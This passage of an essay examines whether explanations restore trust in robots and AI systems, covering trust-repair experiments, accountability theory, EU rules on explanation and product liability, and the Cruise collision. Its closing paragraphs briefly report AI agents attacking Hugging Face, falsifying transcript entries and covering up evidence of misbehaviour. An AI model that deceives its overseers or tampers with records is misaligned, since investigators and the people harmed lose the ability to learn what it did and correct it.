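| Explanation | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The explanation hardly reduced the initial drop in trust, but players who received it regained almost all of the trust they had lost, while the others regained about half. If we picked one player at random from each group at the end of the game, the one who had received the explanation would report more trust about 71% of the time. The recovery took about ten minutes of a roughly 20-minute game.

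Players in both groups regained some trust while the robot helped them with the remaining fires. The explanation may have worked by changing how players interpreted this later help. A player who thinks the robot ignored her may see its return as luck, while one who knows about the evacuation may see the robot as a teammate with sensible priorities.

The explanation did less well on a longer questionnaire, which the players filled in before and after the game. Average trust started at just over 70 points and fell by 6.35 with "I'm busy" and by 5.79 with the explanation. The two falls differ by only about half a point, which is no evidence that the explanation helped, although Webb and colleagues stress that only the first was statistically significant. The rating from 1 to 10 may have reflected the players' reaction to the robot's recent behaviour, while the questionnaire covered many qualities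 that the refusal didn't affect. Answers to single questions about the robot's integrity and teamwork did rise after the explanation and fall without it.

The control message, "I'm busy", is also a problem because it is curt as well as uninformative, and the players may have resented its tone. A polite refusal without a reason would have been a better comparison.

Unlike the explanation about the smudged lens, this one was true within the game, and the trust it restored was deserved. But the players had no way to know it was true, and a robot that had made up the evacuation would presumably have regained just as much trust.

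### Mistakes and choices

The refusing robot could have helped but chose to do something else. Such a choice makes people doubt the robot's integrity or its goodwill towards them, so they judge it differently from a failure of ability. If the care robot mistook the woman for laundry, that was a failure of ability, but the ban on night calls was someone's choice.

*Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025) compared explanations for a partner's failure. Explanations that attributed the failure to an error repaired people's view of the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity, while those that attributed it to a choice repaired only their view of its ability. The results were the same for human and robotic partners.

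This makes sense because explaining a choice confirms that it was deliberate. If the care provider truthfully explains that it blocked night calls to spare its staff false alarms, the family will know that the robot works but may trust the provider less. The players in the firefighting game reacted more favourably to an explained choice, perhaps because rescuing a person is an unusually good reason. Whether such an explanation restores trust may depend, as it should, on whether people approve of the reason.

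An experiment by Bai and Chen, which Webb and colleagues describe, shows how this could tempt a maker to mislead people. A robot departed from a person's directions in a navigation task, then blamed its integrity, its ability or outside circumstances. Blaming outside circumstances repaired trust best, and admitting a failure of integrity repaired it least. A company that chose its explanations for their effect on trust would therefore blame outside circumstances whenever it could. The care provider, for example, would regain more trust by describing the blocked call as a network fault than by admitting its decision about the calling hours.

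In *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025), a denial caused people more discomfort than an apology or an offer of compensation, whether the robot had failed in competence or in integrity. People may thus keep using a robot that denies its mistakes while feeling uneasy about it, and a study of delegation would miss that unease. *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025) found compensation to be the most effective response to repeated violations. Unlike the other responses, which are only words and cost the robot's maker almost nothing, compensation gives people something of value.

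### Repeated errors and the size of the effect

In *Three Strikes and you are out!* (2023), Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan had 240 people work with a robot that made three errors. None of the four responses they tested (apologies, denials, explanations and promises) fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness. Webb and colleagues point out that each new error may have come before people had time to recover from the last one.

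Whether this loss of trust is a problem depends on whether the robot has improved. Someone who stops believing the promises of a robot that has failed three times is probably right. But Esterwood warns in UMSI's *Robot*, a news item from the university's School of Information, that people may not give a robot another chance even if it has adapted after a mistake and would now do better. Robert adds that workers may then bypass the robot and perform worse themselves.

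Studies of trust repair often contradict each other. When Esterwood and Robert (2022) reviewed the literature in *Having The Right Attitude*, three studies had found that a robot's apologies repaired trust and three had found that they didn't. In 2025 they pooled 22 studies, with 3,763 participants in total, that each compared some form of repair with no repair. The delivery-robot study lacked this comparison.

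Apologies and explanations were the most effective strategies for repairing trust, but the overall effect was small. Esterwood, who has studied these strategies for years, called it "so small that it's not practically meaningful" in Hindi's *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (2025). That judgement fits the 2025 average but not necessarily every case, because a few strategies may work well in some situations even when the average effect is small.

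Responses also vary between people. In the firefighting game, players with more negative personal attitudes to robots reported less trust after the refusal (a correlation of −0.38), but not before it. *Would You Trust Me Now?* reports that generally trusting people were more receptive to apologies.

A robot's performance seems to affect trust more than anything it says. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) cites a 2021 meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues, covering 69 studies and 7,769 participants, in which performance was the strongest predictor of trust. In the experiment by Naderi and colleagues, 30 people worked with a four-legged robot on construction tasks. After a failure, the robot showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. People regained 44% of the lost trust in one task and 38% in the other, mostly in their ratings of how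 the robot communicated. Their view of its competence recovered only partly, which is reasonable because an apology doesn't show that the robot can do the task.

### Unearned trust and better detection

In several cases, participants trusted a machine more than its performance justified. Students relied more on an unreliable aid once they knew why it might make mistakes, and a story about a smudged lens made some participants more willing to use a robot that had not improved.

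*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) describes a study by Ayoub and colleagues of a program that assesses claims about COVID-19. Explanations raised people's trust in the program's predictions, more so for false claims than for true ones. Atf and Lewis warn that explanations could make people rely on incorrect information. But the program was meant to identify false claims, so if it correctly labelled a claim as false and the explanation persuaded people to accept that label, their added trust was deserved. The finding would be worrying only if people had come to believe the false claims or the program's wrong predictions.

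People sometimes keep relying on a machine after seeing it fail, even without an explanation. Naderi and colleagues mention studies of emergency evacuations in which people under pressure followed unreliable robots. This doesn't necessarily show much trust in the robots, since a person who can't find the exit may have no better plan.

By contrast, in the wolf and husky experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, far fewer students trusted the classifier after they saw that it relied on snow. This drop was appropriate, because well-calibrated trust should be lower for a bad model.

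The difference may be due to what people could check. The students could see that the highlighted patches of the photographs contained snow and no wolf, and they had taken a machine learning course, so they knew why that was a bad sign. Participants in the hospital simulation couldn't inspect the robot's cameras, and the firefighters couldn't see the person it was rescuing. An explanation may help people detect an error if they can compare it with something in front of them, but when they can't check it, it can only affect whether they feel reassured. This hypothesis is drawn from a few very different studies, none of which was designed to test it.

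For the woman with the care robot, this would make "I don't make calls between ten and six" a useful explanation, because her daughter can test it by lying down in the hallway at eleven one night. "My sensors were dirty, but they have been cleaned" would be much less useful unless someone shows her the sensors.

People may also base their trust on something other than the explanation. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents helped develop a tool that showed them their carbon footprints. The residents appreciated the detailed explanation of how the tool calculated the footprints, but it made little difference to their experience or their intention to use the tool. They trusted the tool largely because they believed researchers had made it rather than a profit-seeking company.

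### The correlation between explainability and trust

Atf and Lewis also pooled the results of 90 studies published between 2017 and 2024 to estimate how strongly explainability and trust are correlated. They use "explainability" more broadly than IEEE 7001 does, to mean any technique that shows how a model works or why it gave a particular output. Sixty of the studies measured trust with questionnaires.

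The pooled correlation was 0.196, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.174 to 0.218, though elsewhere the paper gives 0.194 and an interval from 0.174 to 0.210. A correlation of 0 would mean no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring 0.196 gives about 0.04, so differences in explainability account for around 4% of the differences in trust. The correlation is weak by the scale that Atf and Lewis use, although their abstract calls it moderate.

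The studies' results also varied, and about 78% of that variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. The true correlations had an estimated variance of 0.009, or a standard deviation of about 0.095. By a rough calculation, the true correlation in a new, similar study could therefore be anywhere from about 0 to just under 0.4. The narrow confidence interval is for the average correlation, so it gives a maker little idea of what to expect from adding explanations to a particular product.

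A correlation doesn't show that explanations cause trust. If people rate both how well they understand a system and how much they trust it, those who like the system may give high ratings to both. It is also unclear how the 30 studies that relied on interviews and observation contributed to a pooled correlation.

Even a perfect estimate of the correlation between explanations and trust wouldn't show whether explanations help people trust the right systems. If explanations raised trust in good systems and lowered it in bad ones, a study that tested equal numbers of both could find no average effect. A large positive correlation could mean that explanations make people trust all systems, good or bad. The weak correlation is still good evidence against the claim that explaining a system greatly increases trust in it. Atf and Lewis recommend that designers concentrate on trustworthiness, even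 if trust doesn't immediately follow.

### Short tasks and scripted errors

Most of these experiments put little at stake. Participants in the hospital simulation received $12 for about an hour and lost only points when a delivery failed. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that their simplified game may not reflect how people would use a robot in the real world. Someone who has lain on the floor all night is likely to react more strongly than someone who has lost 100 points, and may care far more about whether an explanation is true.

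The experiments were also short. The game tracked trust for about ten minutes after the refusal, and the hospital simulation lasted an hour, so neither can show whether repaired trust lasts through a week of ordinary use. The woman will see her robot every day for months, and its record over that time may well matter more than anything anyone told her after the accident. Long use can also lead to complacency, as it did for the safety driver in Tempe, and a short experiment would not detect that.

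Scripted errors are more obvious than many real ones. Participants in the hospital simulation learned of each failure immediately. An error like the wrongly cancelled care visit can go unnoticed for a while, and the agent's fluent account of its work may keep everyone's trust high until someone discovers it. Experiments on trust repair begin after people have discovered the error, so they can't show whether explanations help people discover it.

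The researchers usually wrote the explanations as well. They could compare an explanation with an apology or with silence, but this doesn't show whether people respond differently to faithful and unfaithful explanations. That question matters most for systems that can produce a plausible reason for anything. A better experiment would independently vary a care robot's reliability and the faithfulness of its explanations. Some households would have a robot that recognises nearly every fall, and others would have one that often fails. Half of each group would receive faithful explanations and half merely plausible ones. Staged falls would keep the risk low. After several months, researchers could compare how often people in each group relied on the robot when it was right and when it was wrong.

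## What an explanation contributes to accountability

An explanation may not increase the woman's trust in her robot and still be worth having, because she may want someone to answer for the night she spent on the floor. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens (2007) defines accountability as an actor's obligation to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, meaning a body that can question the actor, judge it and impose consequences. Bovens wrote about public institutions in the European Union, but his definition also fits a robot's maker or a care provider.

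Bovens considers transparency a prerequisite for accountability but not a form of it, because it doesn't necessarily involve scrutiny by a particular forum. If the maker posted the robot's log on its website, nobody would have to examine it and the maker wouldn't have to answer questions. He also argues that accountability requires the possibility of sanctions, since otherwise the actor is only providing information. The consequences can be informal. An ombudsman often has no power to punish but can still obtain redress, and bad publicity can end a career.

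Suppose the log shows that the robot recognised the fall and that the rule about calling hours blocked the call. This explanation covers only some of Bovens's elements:

| Element | What the robot's explanation supplies | What must come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | A rule in the settings file | Who asked for the rule and who approved it |
| Obligation | Nothing | The contract or law that made someone responsible for calls at night |
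| Explanation of conduct | The rule blocked the call | Why the care provider introduced the rule |
| Justification | Nothing | The alternatives the provider considered |
| Questions | Facts to ask about | A forum that can ask, and people who must answer |
| Judgement | Part of the evidence | A standard of reasonable care |
| Consequences | Nothing | The power to impose a fine, damages or a change of practice |

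*Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who divides accountability in a similar way. His definition includes establishing facts, assigning causality and responsibility, applying standards to conduct, and being able to impose sanctions for it. A faithful explanation helps establish facts and causality, but it does not by itself establish responsibility, because a person can cause harm without being responsible for it.

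The log is least useful for judging whether the ban on night calls was reasonable. The false alarms might have justified it if the provider's staff had begun to ignore the robots and every resident had another way to call for help at night. The ban would have been careless if the provider could simply have sent night calls to a different number. An investigator would have to learn these facts from the provider's staff and records.

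### Writing down the justification in advance

Some industries require companies to present an assurance case before they use a system. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system will be acceptably safe in a particular setting. Britain adopted such cases for its offshore industry after the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform. In *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022) extend the method from safety to ethics. They consider the use of a system ethically acceptable if nobody affected could reasonably object to it. The developer must argue, among other things, that benefits and remaining risks are fairly distributed and that the system respects people's autonomy.

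The care provider would have had to claim, with evidence, that its residents were adequately protected between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. It would have struggled to write this without noticing that nobody would respond to a fall. After the accident, a court could have compared the provider's reasoning with what happened.

Porter and colleagues illustrate their template with a hypothetical robo-taxi service, so their paper doesn't show whether such arguments improve real decisions. An organisation that writes its own assurance case also has an interest in making it persuasive, so the method works best if the people who bear the risk can challenge the argument. Porter and colleagues intend those people to take part.

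### Many hands and the responsibility gap

Even a complete set of records may not identify one culprit. A manager may have asked for fewer false alarms, a technician may have typed in the hours, and someone before them may have chosen a robot that allowed such a rule. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, and says an organisation's conduct is often the product of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions".

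Bovens distinguishes four ways for a forum to assign responsibility for an organisation's conduct. It can hold responsible the organisation as a whole, its head on behalf of everyone, any member for what all of them did, or each person for their own contribution. Bovens considers the last approach morally the most adequate, but it requires detailed evidence about individuals, and the robot's log contains very little of that. Courts and regulators often hold the organisation responsible instead because they can then judge the outcome without working out who did what.

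The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that there may be nobody to hold responsible for what a learning machine does. On the usual view, people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can control it and know enough to predict it. A machine that learns may follow rules that its maker neither wrote nor could have foreseen. It would then be unfair to blame the maker or the operator, and the machine can't bear the blame. Matthias called this the responsibility gap.

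The ban on night calls leaves no such gap, since people chose it. The misread rug is a better example of one, because no engineer could have predicted that this network would mistake this woman for laundry. But the maker could predict that the network would sometimes miss a person on the floor. It decided how many staged falls to test, whether to add a second kind of sensor, and what to tell buyers about the remaining errors. It can answer for those decisions even if it couldn't foresee the particular mistake. This argument works well for a robot whose network stops learning before sale. It is weaker for one that keeps learning in people's homes, although the maker also chose to sell such a robot.

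Explanations can narrow the gap over time. Once engineers have traced one missed fall to a patterned rug, the manufacturer can't call the next such failure unforeseeable. But this gives the manufacturer a reason not to investigate, because it may later be able to plead ignorance. A duty to investigate serious errors would remove that advantage.

### Blame that lands on the nearest person

Blame can also fall on someone who had little control. Elish calls such people "moral crumple zones", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, except that they protect the technology and its makers by taking the blame. Her case studies include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France flight 447. They show that people can be blamed in this way, but not how often it happens.

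The criminal cases after the Tempe crash fit her description. In 2019 prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation, although the NTSB had also criticised the company's supervision. The different outcomes do not prove unfairness, because the driver did neglect her job and a company can behave badly without committing a crime. It would be fairer to ask whether the operator had the time, information and training to prevent the accident, and who decided how much of each to provide.

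Explanations may make it harder to hold the right people accountable. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* that people may wrongly think those affected by an explainable algorithm control it, and blame them for the result. They also warn that a system that gives reasons for its decisions may itself seem to be at fault, which draws attention away from its developers.

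Suppose the woman had once asked her robot what it would do if she fell, and it had replied that it makes no calls between ten and six. After the accident, the provider's lawyer could argue that she knew the risk and should have worn an alarm bracelet. She shares some responsibility if she could have changed the setting with one tap, but the lawyer's argument is less fair if only the provider could change it.

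Lima and colleagues' argument about how people are likely to react is not evidence that explanations usually have this effect. Telling the woman nothing would hardly have been better, but the robot could name the responsible organisation in its answer: "Your care provider has switched off calls between ten and six. You can ask it to change this." That would be just as easy to understand, and she would know whom to hold to account.

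### The right to learn how a decision was made

European law gives people a right to have some decisions explained, mainly those about matters such as credit. The leading case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract. The company relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a post on a consumer law blog, the customer's credit score was in fact good.

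She invoked the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had neither given her this information nor adequately explained why it couldn't. A different court, responsible for enforcing that ruling, asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what the company had to disclose.

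The Court answered on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. It may be appropriate to give her a counterfactual explanation, which describes how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because that is neither concise nor intelligible.

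The word "actually" rules out a plausible but unfaithful explanation. The customer can't easily detect one by herself, but a regulator or court with access to the system could.

The Court also held that a company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. National law can't automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake. The company therefore no longer decides alone what to withhold, but it doesn't have to show its methods to competitors.

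The judgment mainly provides for the explanation in Bovens's account of accountability and gives the customer material for questions. The CJEU says the explanation is meant to let people understand and challenge the decision. Her right to it doesn't mean that the decision was wrong or that the phone company must offer her a contract. If she learned that Dun & Bradstreet had used an outdated address, for instance, she would still have to get it corrected and apply again.

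### Article 86 and its uncertain date

The AI Act contains a second right, which applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems. Under *Article 86*, as published online by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, a person affected by the decision can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

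BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) states that this information must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, had campaigned for the right. In an opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, the writer questioned how much the right would add if the GDPR already contains a right to explanation, but still expected it to be useful. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. It may add most when a person takes part in the decision, such as when a bank employee refuses a loan after reading a score, because the GDPR's rule concerns decisions based solely on automated processing.

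The date the right took effect is open to argument. *Article 86*, an unofficial copy of the provision, gives 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. But the Digital Omnibus, officially the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the main rules for the uses Article 86 covers to 2 December 2027. The postponement applies to the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading the right has applied since August 2026.

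However, the rules the European Union postponed include those that classify a system as high-risk. A company could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk before December 2027, and that nobody can claim an explanation until then. The opposite reading, that people can claim one sooner, is also plausible, and a court may have to decide.

If a high-risk system was already on the market before the new date, the amended Act covers the organisations that make or use it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that keeps using an unchanged credit-scoring program from 2026 might therefore never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86, although it would still have duties under the GDPR. Organisations that make or use systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

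Neither right would help the woman much. She wants to know why a machine in her flat stayed silent, and neither law was written for that kind of accident.

### Compensation without a full explanation

For her, the EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) is more useful. It treats software as a product and applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer must pay for certain kinds of harm caused by a defective product, even if the manufacturer was not at fault. The victim must prove the defect, the harm and the causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier in several ways.

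Suppose the hours on the floor left the woman with a lasting injury. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, subject to protection for trade secrets. The court can also require the maker to present this evidence in an understandable form. If the maker fails to disclose it, the court must presume that the robot was defective.

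Now suppose that the maker does hand over the log, which contains an image of the woman on the rug and the decision "no fall", but the maker's engineers can't explain why the network classified her as laundry. Under the older rules, that might have ended her case. Under the directive, the court must presume a defect if technical or scientific complexity makes proving one excessively difficult for her and she has shown that a defect is likely. She might show that likelihood with evidence that the same model had missed other people lying on rugs. The preamble adds that a claimant doesn't have to explain an AI system's specific characteristics to show that proof is excessively difficult.

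The court can presume causation in the same way, and must do so once a defect is established and the injury is of a kind that typically results from such a defect. The woman could therefore receive compensation even if no one explains what in the image caused the network's error.

The manufacturer can rebut each presumption. Under the directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, so one error does not make a robot defective. The manufacturer might show that its robot misses only one fall in 500 and that it told buyers so. The presumptions will probably make manufacturers pay for harm they didn't cause in some cases, but the manufacturer is usually in the best position to keep the evidence that would clear it, and the presumptions give it a reason to do so.

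In the Benavides case, the plaintiffs could not prove that Tesla had withheld the crash data on purpose. The directive's presumption doesn't depend on a company's intentions, so a European court could have presumed a defect while Tesla failed to produce data it held.

Its usefulness also depends on who made the mistake. If the cause was the ban on night calls, the maker can reply that the robot did what its owner told it to. The woman could argue that a fall alarm is defective if someone can silently switch off its emergency calls. If that argument failed, she would have to sue the care provider for negligence, where the directive's presumptions don't apply. The European Commission proposed similar help for fault-based claims in its AI Liability Directive, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

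The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, so the Austrian phone customer, who was refused a contract, couldn't have used it. Paying a claim may also leave the fault in place. The maker could compensate the woman and keep selling robots that mistake people for laundry, at least until the claims cost more than fixing the fault.

### Cruise's account of a collision

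Some authorities can act before anyone sues, but they depend on what the company tells them. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision, after which the car was programmed to pull over. The car then dragged her about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath.

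Cruise met officials the next day. According to a review that it later commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, its staff intended the video to show what had happened and didn't mention the dragging themselves. Connection problems interrupted the video in some of the meetings. More than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said Cruise had shown it only the part up to the car's first stop, which Cruise disputed. The department suspended the company's permits for driverless cars on 24 October.

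Cruise also left the dragging out of a written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator for vehicle safety. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay the regulator $1.5 million. In November, the company admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500,000.

The Quinn Emanuel review, which Cruise commissioned, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that the evidence established intent to mislead them. Cruise's later admission to prosecutors is harder to reconcile with such a mild conclusion.

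The car's record was complete enough to show what had happened. People gave a misleading account by selecting only part of it, though much of what they selected was true. A regulator who received only that part would have studied whether the car braked quickly enough for a pedestrian another driver had knocked into its path. The regulator would have had no reason to examine the car's decision to pull over, which was the clearer error and the one most likely to recur.

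The California department said it had learned of the dragging from another government agency. Bovens describes the "problem of many eyes", in which an organisation answers to several forums that apply different standards. Having several forums burdens the organisation, but here it helped to expose the omission. The department could also suspend Cruise's permits immediately, without waiting for a satisfactory explanation.

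### Investigators who can compel evidence

In the United States, the NTSB can subpoena evidence and testimony. METR and Redwood Research had no such power at OpenAI, which withheld the main model from them. An investigator with legal powers could have demanded the model and questioned staff under oath about why it was unavailable.

Legal powers don't make investigators fully independent, since the NTSB still needed Uber's help to replay the software's data after the Tempe crash. Legal powers can also make witnesses cautious. The American system reduces this problem by separating investigation from punishment. Federal law bars the use of the NTSB's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, and courts and regulators impose the consequences. Bovens describes a similar division between audit offices, which can expose waste but usually can't enforce improvements, and parliaments, which can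 put pressure on ministers.

The European Union's AI Act, as amended in July 2026, gives public bodies that protect fundamental rights access to documents. They can request information from the national authority that supervises AI products, which must, where necessary, obtain it from the company that made or uses the system. This may be enough for a case about discrimination in hiring. To find out why a software agent attacked another company, investigators would also need to rerun the model, which access to documents doesn't let them do.

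In *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), more than 30 people from insurers, universities, AI companies and other organisations propose that governments require companies to disclose severe incidents involving AI agents, much as US securities rules do for cyberattacks. For other incidents, they propose a voluntary, anonymised database at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, modelled on the one NASA runs for aviation. They also recommend that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim.

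The last proposal addresses a weakness of compensation, because the company would have to investigate the error to be paid. An insurer can impose a serious consequence by refusing payment, but it is an unusual forum because it answers to its shareholders and customers, not to the person who was harmed. It may also want to keep the report confidential, so the victim and the regulator would need a right to see at least the findings.

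The anonymised database helps engineers learn from errors, but it can't provide accountability by Bovens's definition, because nobody can hold an actor to account without knowing who it is. Anonymity may produce more reports, particularly of errors that nearly caused harm, and engineers can learn from these without anyone being punished. Trout and colleagues suggest combining such a database with compulsory disclosure of severe incidents. This makes sense provided that "severe" is defined precisely enough to stop a company from reporting an incident anonymously when it should disclose it.

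Several of the proposal's authors work for insurers, and the lead author works for a company that specialises in insuring AI, so they may profit if insurance becomes central to AI safety. The paper notes that its listed authors don't necessarily endorse every claim. The possible conflict of interest is a reason not to leave all the investigating to insurers, but it doesn't justify dismissing the proposals.

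In September 2026 METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate on the attack on Hugging Face and on how to anticipate future incidents with AI agents. The Senate is a political forum and, unlike METR, can compel witnesses to appear. It is less suited to technical work that may take months, and would need to rely on specialists for that work.

Companies may object that outside investigators could leak trade secrets or details of security weaknesses. The CJEU's solution for credit scores could work here too, with an authority deciding how much of the disputed material others may see.

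A legal power to demand records is of little use if the records are false. In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems had begun to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that companies should protect the tools they use to observe these systems as security-critical infrastructure. In the Hugging Face case, an investigator with a subpoena would have received the same transcripts, including the entries the agents had falsified, unless OpenAI had kept a copy its agents could not change.
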